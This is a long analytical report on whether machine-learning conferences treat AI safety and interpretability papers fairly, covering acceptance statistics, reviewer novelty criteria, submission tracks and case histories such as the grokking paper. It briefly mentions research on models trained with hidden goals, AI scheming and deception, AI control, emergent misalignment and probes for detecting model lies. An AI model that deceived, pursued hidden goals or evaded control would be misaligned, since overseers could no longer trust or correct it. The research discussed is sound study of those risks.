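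### Does topic matter once the scores are known?

A topic could have a low acceptance rate because reviewers give its papers low scores, or because area chairs are stricter with papers that have the same scores. To look for the second effect, Xu and colleagues fitted a model of this form to 48,800 papers:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A_i) = f_y(S_i) + \sum_k \delta_k Z_{ik}$$

Here $P(A_i)$ is the chance that ICLR accepts paper $i$, and the logit turns that chance into log-odds. The curve $f_y$ relates a paper's mean score $S_i$ to acceptance in year $y$. $Z_{ik}$ is 1 if the paper belongs to topic $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_k$ is the extra effect of that topic. If only the score and the year mattered, every $\delta_k$ would be zero.

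Adding the topics improved the model's fit by 180.4. Irrelevant topics would improve it by about 146 on average, and by at least 180.4 about 2.8% of the time. The result held up when Xu and colleagues also accounted for the reviewers' confidence, their disagreement and the length of their reviews. But the improvement is modest for so many papers, which suggests that the effect is small for most topics.

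The study also found that, among ICLR 2026 papers with a mean score of about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. The gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles of acceptance rate was 15.29 points.

Much of this could be noise. Even if area chairs ignored topic, two topics with 100 papers each in this score range would typically differ by 4 to 5 points, and two with 50 papers each by 6 or 7.

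Across the study's six years, ICLR accepted 52.6% of the papers scoring about 5.0 in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. Xu and colleagues warn that this eightfold difference is extreme rather than typical. They picked the top and bottom five out of 55 topics after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap. If all 55 topics had the same true acceptance rate and about 78 papers each, chance alone would still produce an average of about 39% in the top five and about 20% in the bottom five.

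The eightfold ratio also combines years with different average scores. According to Paper Copilot, the mean score of ICLR submissions was 5.12 in 2025 and 4.21 in 2026, so a paper with a 5.0 was slightly below average in 2025 but well above average in 2026. A topic that grew sharply in 2026 would therefore seem to have lenient area chairs even if they treated it like any other.

### Equal scores need not mean equal quality

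Suppose, using invented numbers, that ICLR accepted 40% of interpretability papers with a score of 5 and 50% of other papers with the same score. The area chairs might be unfair to interpretability, or they might be correcting for generous reviewers who give a 5 to weaker papers. Different people review different topics, and ICLR has no procedure for putting their scores on a common scale.

Xu and colleagues tested some simple explanations for the differences between topics, and none fit the data. Reviewers on the strictest topics didn't report more confidence, as they should have if they were strict because they were experts. Acceptance rates hadn't fallen most in the areas that grew most, as they should have if rapid growth had brought in weak papers. Adjusting the scores so that every area had the same average and spread still left 79% of the variation between areas. More complicated versions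 of these explanations could still be right.

Comparing papers with equal scores has a more serious drawback. It can only detect bias that enters after scoring, but critics complain mainly about reviewers. If reviewers take half a point off every paper without a new method, the comparison will miss the penalty because the scores already include it. Finding bias in the scores would require a separate measure of the papers' quality.

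### What ICLR's own subject areas show

Authors submitting to ICLR choose a primary area from a list that currently includes "interpretability and explainable AI" and "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". ICLR publishes the area, scores and decision for each reviewed paper, so anyone could calculate each area's acceptance rate, but there seems to be no reliable published figure for either of these two.

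The best substitute is from 2024, when the second area was called "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR accepted 30% of papers in this area, compared with 31% of all submissions. Both rates count withdrawn papers as rejected. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) counts 535 papers in the area, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. A large penalty for the area as a whole is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The area also includes fairness and privacy papers, and safety papers could have done worse than those.

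Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this area as one of the three with the most extreme disadvantages in 2024. That seems inconsistent with a 30% acceptance rate, unless they mean a disadvantage compared with other papers that had the same scores. They caution that the area's vague definition may be partly responsible.

The study by Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether a language model could choose papers. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions many times, and ranked them by the results. If ICLR had accepted the same number of papers from the top of this ranking, it would have accepted 51% of the societal considerations papers instead of 30%, and 12% of the learning theory papers instead of 50%. The model's choices averaged about as many citations as the papers ICLR accepted (20.0 and 19.4).

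This doesn't mean that ICLR should have accepted more safety papers. The model tended to favor applied work, familiar topics and famous institutions, and it may not have understood the theory papers. But the result illustrates how much an area's acceptance rate can depend on the judge's taste, even when the accepted papers end up equally well cited.

Individual cases are easier to find than acceptance rates, but less useful. Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles to make a public list of ICLR 2025 submissions related to interpretability, with their review scores and, for some, a personal excitement rating. Rigg rated *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* 2.9 out of 3, but its reviewers gave it 3, 5, 3 and 3 out of 10. The safety paper by Qi and colleagues that NeurIPS had rejected got 10, 8, 10 and 10. Rigg chose papers by keyword and interest and didn't record decisions, so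 the list can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

The same gap exists at NeurIPS, where reviews of rejected papers are public only if their authors opt in. When Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their study with NeurIPS 2024 papers, they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. They want conferences to publish acceptance rates for each area and score. ICLR already releases the data needed to do this.

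### Interpretability at language-processing conferences

Conferences on natural language processing do publish acceptance rates by subject. ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) show that the conference accepted 29 of 95 papers in its interpretability track, or 30.5%. The overall rate was 25.2%, leaving out desk-rejected and withdrawn papers as the track figures do. ACL's headline rate of 22.7% includes those papers. With only 95 papers in the track, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

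*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a later year, when ACL was also accepting papers to Findings, a companion publication for sound papers that don't make the main programme. Of the 189 papers submitted directly to the interpretability track, 24.3% got into the main conference and another 28.0% into Findings. The averages across all listed tracks work out at about 23.8% and 21.6%. Interpretability papers therefore did about as well as other papers in the main conference and somewhat better in Findings.

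But these rates are a poor test of bias against a subject. The senior area chairs of each track had a target acceptance rate of about 22% for the main conference, so they would have accepted a similar share of interpretability papers even if reviewers had disliked the whole subject.

The report's figures by type of contribution are more informative because each type includes papers from different tracks. They show the share of fully reviewed papers that ACL accepted to either the main conference or Findings.

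| Contribution | Acceptance rate with it | Acceptance rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Software and pre-trained models | 56.8% | 45.6% |
| Data resources | 49.3% | 46.4% |
| Reproduction studies | 66.3% | 46.5% |
| Engineering experiments | 46.7% | 47.3% |

The advantages for interpretability and software papers are too large to be due to chance alone. Interpretability papers submitted outside the interpretability track did almost as well as those inside it, so the track doesn't explain their advantage. These are the best available figures on papers resembling tool papers, and they count against the critics' view.

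These results may not apply to ICLR or NeurIPS. ACL 2023 tried to match each paper with reviewers interested in its type of contribution, and more than three-quarters of reviews came from someone who matched the paper in both subject and contribution type. It also gave reviewers written advice against shortcuts such as rejecting a paper because it doesn't beat the state of the art. Rogers and colleagues say they can't tell how much the matching helped. Authors could also tick several contribution types, so many of the software papers probably presented a new method too. Some software papers released a language model instead of a tool for studying one.

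### The growth of safety papers

Far more is known about accepted safety papers than about rejected ones. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, using their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
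|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability was the largest group, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Conferences clearly don't exclude these subjects. But a share of accepted papers is not an acceptance rate, as this identity makes clear:

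$$\text{share of acceptances} = \text{share of submissions} \times \frac{\text{area's acceptance rate}}{\text{overall acceptance rate}}$$

Safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, but whether they fared worse than other papers depends on their share of submissions. If that share was also 8.3%, they were accepted at the same rate as other papers. If it was 12%, their acceptance rate was about 30% below average.

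Safety's share of accepted papers has grown about 25-fold since 2019, and this must be mostly due to more submissions. The overall acceptance rate is about 27%, so even if safety papers had gone from that rate to all being accepted, their share would have grown less than fourfold.

ICLR's submission data can't supply the missing number. Authors put 1,512 ICLR 2026 submissions, or 7.7%, in the area that includes alignment and safety, but dividing one share by the other wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the language model's 8.3% measures something different. ICLR's area includes fairness and excludes most interpretability, whereas the language model excluded fairness and included interpretability. The language model's 2026 figure also covers ICML.

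The exact shares are also uncertain because the language model saw only titles and abstracts, and the boundary of "safety" is vague. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, that would add about 535 false safety papers, almost a quarter of all those it labelled safety. The true error rate was probably lower, because the model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, and even if all 9 were mistakes, that would be 0.3%. So the growth is real unless the error rate has risen a lot since then. It could have risen somewhat, because authors now have more reason to mention safety in an abstract.

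Counts of interpretability papers depend even more on the definition used. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 415 papers on mechanistic interpretability and related analysis among the language-model papers at that one conference. DeepSeek's total for 23 conferences was only 657, presumably because it counted interpretability papers only when it classified them as safety research.

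The growth may also be weak evidence of how well the people who complain are doing. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Some links are probably missing, but most of the new safety papers seem to come from researchers outside the established safety community, who may write more conventional papers.

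Other counts have the same limitation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics and society, but it also counts only accepted papers.

### The papers that never appear

Some kinds of safety research are almost absent from the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers, only 5 were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. Another 9 were about control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and 34 were about scheming and deception.

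Some of this comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could go into only one of 17 groups, so a paper that builds a deceptive model and then studies its internals might count as either deception or interpretability. These topics are also new. But they are close to what critics mean by phenomenon reports, so it matters whether the missing papers were rejected or never submitted.

The number of accepted papers can't show whether papers on model organisms fare worse without the number of submissions. At a 27% acceptance rate, about 19 submissions would be expected to yield 5 accepted papers. If researchers had submitted 100, the acceptance rate would be 5%, which would be very hard to explain by luck.

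ICLR's public records could settle part of this question. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) collected the abstracts and decisions for all of the roughly 24,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. Extending that collection to 2026 and running the same classifier on all of it would show how many submissions were about model organisms and what happened to them.

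Papers that nobody submitted are harder to find. A researcher could list preprints, company reports and forum posts on these topics and search for each among ICLR's submissions. Titles change, so the search would have to use authors and abstracts too. A paper missing from ICLR might have been rejected by NeurIPS or ICML without a public record, so the researcher would still have to ask its authors.

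Researchers' reasons for not submitting papers matter because non-submission can distort an acceptance rate in either direction. Suppose researchers write 100 papers on model organisms but, expecting hostile reviews, submit only the 40 most conventional. If a conference accepts 12, the 30% acceptance rate looks fair, even though researchers withheld 60 papers for fear of unfair review. Now suppose the best 60 papers come from AI companies whose staff don't need conference papers for their careers and publish on the company website instead. If the conference accepts 6 of the other 40, the 15% rate looks like prejudice, even though it is low because the submitted papers are weaker.

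Both explanations are plausible. Farquhar's, that many alignment researchers never learned to write for these conferences, would also reduce submissions even if reviewers were fair. An acceptance rate for safety papers would therefore be useful evidence about how conferences treat the papers they receive, but it couldn't show how many papers researchers never submit.

### How many papers a fair comparison needs

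Small differences in acceptance rates are hard to detect. A common standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of finding a real gap (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. To compare two equal groups, the number of papers needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual acceptance rate and $d$ is the gap. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. ICLR accepted about 27% of submissions in 2026, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 0.03², or about 3,400 papers in each group.

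A researcher comparing one area with the rest of a large conference needs fewer papers from that area, because the other papers add very little noise.

| Gap to detect | Papers in each of two equal groups | Papers in one area, compared with the rest of ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,400 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 1,240 | 640 |
| 10 points | 310 | 160 |

ICLR 2026 had 689 submissions in explainable AI and 1,512 in the area that includes alignment and safety. That is enough to detect a gap of about 5 points for the first and a little over 3 points for the second, using a single year's data. Pooling several years would help further, as long as each paper is compared with others from the same year. (ICLR's overall acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026.)

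A penalty against phenomenon reports, the papers in dispute, would be harder to detect. No public label identifies them, so a researcher would have to read submissions and sort them by hand, preferably without knowing the decisions. If a half-point penalty from reviewers cut the acceptance rate by about 10 percentage points, as in the earlier NeurIPS example, detecting it reliably would take roughly 310 phenomenon reports and 310 method papers.

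Comparing scores instead of decisions would take much less work. The mean scores of ICLR 2026 papers had a standard deviation of 1.15, according to Paper Copilot. Replacing $p(1-p)$ in the formula with 1.15² and $d$ with half a point gives about 83 papers of each kind, which a few people could read in a month or two. They would still have to judge whether the two groups were equally good, however large the sample.

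## What reviewers count as novel and significant

Reviewers usually want a sound paper to be novel, meaning different from earlier work, and significant, meaning that its result matters to other people. Much of the dispute over whether phenomenon reports are as good as method papers is about novelty, because a paper can be new either by introducing a method or by using familiar methods to discover something that nobody knew.

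A paper can have a new method, a new finding or significance without the other two. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the phenomenon report that won a prize at ICLR, had an important new finding but no new way to build or train a model. A researcher can invent a technique that works about as well as existing ones and leads to no new findings. NeurIPS gives its reviewers an example of significance without novelty, a proof that a linear classifier, which separates categories with a straight line, can't separate categories whose boundary is curved. The result matters a lot, but readers either know it already or wouldn't be surprised by it.

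"Not novel" is ambiguous. A reviewer may mean that an earlier paper reported the same result, which is a serious objection to anything except a replication. But the reviewer may only mean that the technique is old, which is no objection to a phenomenon report, or that the result was predictable, which depends on what that reviewer expected.

### The written rules at NeurIPS

In its 2026 reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that new insights into existing methods or improved efficiency are equally valuable. It asks them to judge significance by whether others are likely to use or build on the work, and whether it demonstrably advances understanding.

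The five contribution types adjust these criteria. The examples in the table are ones that NeurIPS published to help authors choose.

| Type | What reviewers should look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | The standard criteria | *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
| Theory | Correct proofs and sensible assumptions; experiments are optional | *Neural Tangent Kernel* |
| Use-Inspired | A real need outside the NeurIPS community; familiar methods are fine if the paper analyses why they work or fail | *Estimating Canopy Height at Scale* |
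| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too big to validate in one paper, that could change how people work | *Capsule networks* |
| Negative Results | A surprising result about an important question, backed by deeper analysis | *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* |

Reviewers can accept conceptual arguments as support for Concept & Feasibility papers, so this category could suit the conceptual alignment papers that Shimi and Carey thought were hard to publish. But the bar is high for both significance and originality. Authors can leave part of an idea untested, but they must support their claims strongly. NeurIPS contrasts this with the partly supported ideas that people bring to workshops.

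The Negative Results rules address the complaint by Bowers, whose reviewers wanted him to solve the problems he had found. Under these rules, a paper doesn't need to offer a way to mitigate its finding. The result must contradict a popular belief, so an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough. The paper must also analyse the result through proofs or careful experiments guided by a plausible conjecture.

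Judging by one example, reviewers don't require a complete explanation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* showed that two standard explanations couldn't account for why neural networks work on new data, but it offered only speculation about what the right explanation might be.

A paper that reports a phenomenon without a fix can be submitted as General or Negative Results, and each has a drawback. The standard for General papers isn't especially high, but reviewers have no written instruction that a fix is unnecessary. Negative Results includes that instruction but sets a higher standard. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

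The examples are also easier to judge now than they would have been at submission. A reviewer in 2026 who reads that *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* belongs under General already knows that it became famous, so the example is little help in judging an odd result from an unknown team.

NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published acceptance rates by contribution type. Even if it releases them, a low rate for Negative Results might only mean that reviewers applied the high bar as instructed. A better test would be whether reviewers of these papers stopped asking for fixes.

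### What reviewers reward in practice

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to score "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance" separately. Reviewers could therefore credit a new finding separately from a new technique, but they couldn't easily separate novelty from significance. In a review quoted in *SC4ANM* (2025), a score of 3 means that the contributions are "significant and somewhat new", which doesn't fit a paper that is very new but unimportant.

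In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) took the 100 papers with the highest technical marks and the 100 with the lowest, using only papers whose reviewers largely agreed, and did the same for empirical marks. Their figures imply that ICLR accepted 88 of the papers with the highest technical marks and 95 of those with the highest empirical marks, but only 1 paper from each of the two lowest-marked groups.

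So reviewers' opinions of novelty are closely related to acceptance, at least at the extremes, and equally so for empirical and technical novelty. That is mildly encouraging for papers that report a new phenomenon. But the same paper can have high marks for both, so these figures don't show that a new finding is enough without a new technique. The marks and decisions are public, so anyone could test this more directly by comparing papers with high empirical and low technical marks to papers with the reverse.

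The marks may not measure novelty very well either. Liu and Zhai tested a system in which a language model rates a paper's novelty after reading it alongside a summary of related work. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' technical marks. When they substituted a summary meant for a different paper, the correlation was still 0.68, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone. The system also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper in the related work. Its ratings evidently reflected general quality, inferred from the title and abstract, and Liu and Zhai conclude that reviewers' novelty marks are also confounded with quality.

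ICLR has since replaced the two marks with one for contribution, alongside marks for soundness and presentation. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Madeline Kitch and Nihar Shah used 75,859 ICLR 2026 reviews to work out how well each mark predicts the overall score. Contribution accounted for 47% of the marks' combined predictive power, more than either soundness or presentation.

The link between each mark and the overall score also depends on the paper's other marks. When the other marks were 1 or 2 out of 4, one more point on the remaining mark was associated with an overall score only about 0.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10. When the other marks were 3 or 4, the difference was about 1.2 points. If reviewers see little contribution in a replication study, extra rigour probably can't make up for it.

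This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove what causes a high score. A reviewer who likes a paper may decide on the overall score first and then choose a contribution mark to match. "Contribution" is also vague and could cover a method, a finding or a useful library.

Reviewers weigh the marks differently. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 16% of decisions would change if everyone turned their marks into an overall score the way the typical reviewer does. The estimate is rough because it leaves out area chairs' judgement. Some reviewers may also have good reasons for their overall scores that the three marks don't capture.

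### What "not novel" means in a review

Reviewers' written comments are more informative than their scores. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) studied 182 ICLR 2025 submissions whose reviewers had discussed novelty at length. It found that reviewers often checked a submission's claims against earlier work themselves and pointed out missing comparisons. Reviewers differed in whether they judged the paper as a whole or each contribution separately, and in whether they focused on new methods or considered the whole system.

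Reviewers also distinguished better implementation from conceptual advances. This is reasonable for a method paper, where a gain may come from tuning rather than the proposed idea, but a tool paper's whole contribution may be a better implementation.

Two reviewers of the same paper agreed about its novelty only 62.8% of the time. A language model judged whether they agreed, and the researchers had chosen papers whose reviewers wrote a lot about novelty, so agreement could be higher or lower for ordinary submissions. Still, the result fits Liu, Guo and colleagues' finding that the two NeurIPS 2021 committees mostly raised different points about the same paper.

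Sometimes it isn't clear whether a comment is about novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) used software to pick out novelty remarks from ICLR 2026 reviews. A human annotator disputed three of them, judging that two weren't about novelty and that one marked as criticism was praise. Reviewers also praise kinds of novelty other than new techniques. One liked a paper for being unlike most ICLR papers, especially in its use of historical archives.

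Older evidence about what the field values comes from Birhane and colleagues, who in 2022 examined the values expressed in highly cited machine learning papers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that 96% of those papers appealed to performance and 89% to generalization (working well on new data). More than half explicitly valued real-world use. These figures describe how successful authors presented their work, and those authors may have been guessing at what reviewers wanted. A paper that reports a phenomenon can also mention performance, even if only to report that it got worse.

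Reviewers can also mistake complexity for novelty. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, one team gets an improvement from a simple idea and also reports two things that didn't work. Another team gets the same improvement by combining three ideas and never tests which of them mattered. The second paper looks more inventive even though it is less informative.

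### The track for evaluations, datasets and tools

Some tool papers fit a track other than the main one. This year NeurIPS renamed its datasets and benchmarks track Evaluations & Datasets and widened its scope. It defines evaluation as everything people use to "test, stress-test, audit, compare, and interpret" AI systems. Papers in this track don't have to introduce a model or outperform earlier work, and they appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers.

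The track has a category for evaluation tools. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether the tool is robust and usable, whether other people could install and extend it from the documentation, and whether it fills a real gap and could be widely adopted. To count as original, its design must go meaningfully beyond existing solutions. Authors must normally submit working code, and reviewers should reject a paper that lacks it without a convincing reason.

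It is unclear whether software for studying a model's internals belongs here. The definition includes the word "interpret", which helps, but authors also have to explain which claims about AI systems their tool helps people evaluate. A library for checking whether a model has a hidden goal would clearly qualify, but one for finding out how a model does arithmetic is a harder case, because its users want to understand the model and may not have an evaluation in mind.

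NeurIPS (2026) advises authors to decide ambiguous cases by how they want reviewers to judge the paper, and to frame it accordingly. The arithmetic library paper could include a section on auditing models, which might be useful or might resemble the hasty fix that authors add to a phenomenon report. Authors who choose the wrong track can't switch, and the organisers may reject an irrelevant paper without review.

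The track is also open to some phenomenon reports. NeurIPS welcomes negative results there, including failures of deployed AI systems, if the experiments are thorough and bring new insight. A report that chatbots behave badly in some situation could therefore go to this track instead of the main one.

NeurIPS also tells reviewers in this track to cite the earlier work they have in mind when they criticise a paper's novelty, since authors can't respond properly to a vague complaint.

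### Are phenomena worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar challenge the idea that a surprising phenomenon is valuable in itself. They discuss three famous examples. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise, then fall again as the network gets bigger. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small part that, trained alone, could do as well as the whole network after training.

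They argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets don't matter much in practice. Double descent generally goes away with the usual precautions against overfitting. Researchers have seen grokking mainly on small artificial tasks, and nobody has a practical way to find lottery tickets before training. Explaining such a phenomenon for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

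Jeffares and van der Schaar offer a joke theory of double descent and grokking. They round a network's parameters, count how many are prime numbers, and show that the count tracks performance in examples of both. The pattern is real, but they call the theory a narrow ad hoc hypothesis because it fits the cases that inspired it and predicts nothing else. They prefer explanations that improve a broad theory. For example, double descent made researchers reconsider the standard belief that a model too complex for its data will do worse on new examples.

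One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that funders and researchers make such guesses all the time, and that a noisy guess is better than a random one. They accept a second objection, that curiosity alone drives some research, but think most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually.

They criticise weak, ad hoc explanations of phenomena more than reports of the phenomena themselves, and they want the field to reward exploratory studies that map out when a phenomenon occurs and how strong it is. A reviewer who insists that a phenomenon report include an explanation may get an ad hoc one.

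They also limit the argument to phenomena that rarely appear in real applications. Bad behaviour in a widely used chatbot is already a practical problem. The argument applies better to model organisms, because researchers give them their flaws deliberately. A safety researcher would answer that behaviour that is rare or artificial now could become common and dangerous in more capable models. This reply is fair if the paper gives some reason to expect that, but otherwise it could justify studying almost anything.

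Conferences accept many papers that mention these famous phenomena. Jeffares and van der Schaar searched the papers accepted in 2024 for the names of the phenomena and found that 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR contained at least one. Many of these papers may only mention the phenomenon in passing. Follow-up work on a famous observation is also probably easier to get accepted than the first report of an obscure one.

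### Three invented submissions

**An unexplained behaviour in four models.** Researchers notice that four chatbots from different companies check their arithmetic less often after the user thanks them. The effect persists when the wording changes, but the researchers don't know what causes it. The paper has a new finding but no new method, and its significance depends on how large the effect is and how often people thank chatbots during calculations.

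The paper could go to the main track as a General paper, or to Evaluations & Datasets as a study of a failure in deployed systems. Submitting it as a Negative Results paper would be risky, since the researchers have no tested conjecture about the cause.

Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether four models are enough. One might argue that a quirk found in four companies' models can't be an accident of a single training run. Another might reply that the companies train on much of the same text, so the models don't count as four independent cases. Both could fairly ask for more tasks and better controls, but demanding a training method that removes the effect would go against the spirit of the rules.

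Reviewers might also disagree about whether the result is surprising, especially since it is easy to think of an explanation after reading the abstract. Authors could guard against this by asking other researchers to predict the result before seeing it. They could then use the predictions to measure whether the result meets Nakkiran and Belkin's standard that a reasonable fraction of experts would have guessed wrong.

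A paper might present a faster software library for activation patching, a technique that copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. An experiment that took 40 hours now takes 2 and gives the same answer. The paper has no new finding and arguably no new method, but it could save many researchers a lot of time.

Improved efficiency can count as originality under the General rules. In Evaluations & Datasets, the team would have to show that the library supports evaluation and goes meaningfully beyond existing tools. A reviewer who sees only standard programming tricks could reasonably say that the library adds too little to existing tools, but another could reasonably say that a twentyfold speedup makes it possible to study models that previously required too much compute. Including one such study would help the team's case, since reviewers can judge a completed study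 more easily than a claim about what the library makes possible.

The best evidence for a tool is that people already use it, but that is hard to show in an anonymous submission. Until this year, the track didn't hide authors' names from reviewers by default. NeurIPS says it now hides them, with exceptions mainly for datasets that can't be anonymised. A team with a popular public library may have to submit an anonymised copy and leave out the details that would prove its popularity.

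A 2025 conference paper reported that a probe could tell whether a language model was lying with 90% accuracy. Another team tries to replicate the result and gets 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

This wouldn't meet the Negative Results standard on its own. But the team might then discover that the lies in the original dataset were longer than the true statements, and that the probe was mostly measuring length. The paper would then have an analysis that could change how people test lie detectors. It might also suit Evaluations & Datasets, where NeurIPS counts exposing the limits of established evaluation practices as original.

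Reviewers could still disagree about whether the failure is surprising. Someone who had planned to use the probe would be surprised, but an expert who never trusted it might not be, and could mark the paper down for confirming what they already suspected. Reviewers could also disagree about whether the mistake was in the original work or the replication. A team that used the original code and contacted the original authors would deserve more trust than one that rebuilt everything from the published description.

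The reproducibility track is the best fit for the first version of the paper, provided that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted it. But NeurIPS limits the track to studies of work published since 2025, so a failed replication of an influential paper from 2023 would be ineligible.

If the replication had succeeded, the team would have even fewer options. The result wouldn't be negative or surprising, so outside the reproducibility track they would have to persuade reviewers that confirming a published claim is a contribution.

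## What happened to well-known phenomenon reports and tools

People on both sides of this argument often cite famous papers. Tracing a few of them from first appearance to final venue shows what reviewers objected to and what authors changed, but not how reviewers treat forgotten papers.

The 2025 review of mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues is a useful source of examples because it was not written with peer review in mind. It cites four of the eight works below: an analysis of grokking, a study of one circuit in GPT-2, and two studies of sparse autoencoders. The other four, which fill obvious gaps, are a paper on activation steering, a safety phenomenon report that came out just after the review, and two software tools, TransformerLens and NNsight.

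| Work | Early public version | Later venue |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of grokking | Forum post, August 2022 | ICLR 2023, oral presentation |
| Circuit in GPT-2 | Preprint, November 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 workshop, then ICLR 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Forum post and NeurIPS workshop, 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| Anthropic's study of sparse autoencoders | Company website, 2023 | None known |
| Activation steering | Forum post and preprint, 2023 | Submitted to ICLR 2025, still listed as a preprint |
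| Emergent misalignment | Preprint, February 2025 | ICLR 2025 workshop, ICML 2025, *Nature* 2026 |
| TransformerLens | Open-source software | None known |
| NNsight | Preprint, July 2024 | ICLR 2025 |

Five of the eight reports and tools reached the main programme of ICLR or ICML, and all five were public before a conference accepted them. No rejection is confirmed for any of the eight. The safety-training paper by Qi and colleagues is a better example of a famous paper that was rejected at first, because NeurIPS turned it down before it won a prize at ICLR.

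### Grokking: a paper that ICLR readily accepted

In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a long study of a very small model, on the Alignment Forum. The model had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, after the long delay typical of grokking.

Nanda and Lieberum found that the model had learned to turn each number into a rotation around a circle, combine the rotations, and read the answer off the result. To track how this algorithm developed, they removed one component of it at each point in training, in a way that should barely affect memorised answers, and measured how much worse the model became. This drop in performance grew smoothly long before the model suddenly improved on new sums.

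Nanda, Chan and colleagues published the conference version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in 2023. ICLR placed it in the top 25% and gave it an oral presentation. The paper studied a toy model and did not beat any benchmark. The researchers had submitted it under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", the broad area that then included both interpretability and AI safety.

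The title puts the measurements first. Nanda had already mentioned "progress measures" in a comment under the forum post, so the paper gave them more prominence rather than adding them as a new method to please reviewers.

In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", but he gave most of the credit to a co-author, Lawrence Chan, who did nearly all the work of turning the post into a paper. The improvement may therefore have come more from preparing the paper for reviewers than from their comments. Less helpfully, some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix, a mild example of the pressure that critics describe.

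Nanda wasn't sure whether submitting to ICLR had been worth it. The paper had more than 100 citations in under a year, though Nanda discounted many of them as routine references to the field. Nanda guessed that ICLR accounted for less than half of the project's success in attracting people to the field, and that a Twitter thread with 300,000 views did much more. The conference mainly made the work easier to cite and made it look more legitimate.

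Nanda also thinks people overrate the result. The techniques were specific to modular addition and don't help much with real language models, and grokking appears only under specific training settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a similar complaint about grokking research in general. If reviewers were as fixated on practical performance as critics say, this paper should have had trouble in review.

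Nanda points out that the grokking paper had one big advantage. Many people outside interpretability already wanted to understand grokking, so reviewers didn't need to be persuaded that the phenomenon mattered.

### A circuit and two studies of sparse autoencoders

ICLR 2023 also accepted *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues. They studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a book to". The correct completion is "Tom", and they identified which attention heads (components that move information between words) work together to produce it.

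The November 2022 preprint reports 26 heads, while the ICLR version reports 28. The abstract of the NeurIPS workshop version also gives 28, so the change may have had nothing to do with ICLR. Comparing early and late versions of a paper often can't show why it changed.

The sparse autoencoder paper took a similar route, from an announcement on LessWrong to a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and then publication at ICLR 2024. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and reports that sparse autoencoder features were easier to interpret than the alternatives tested.

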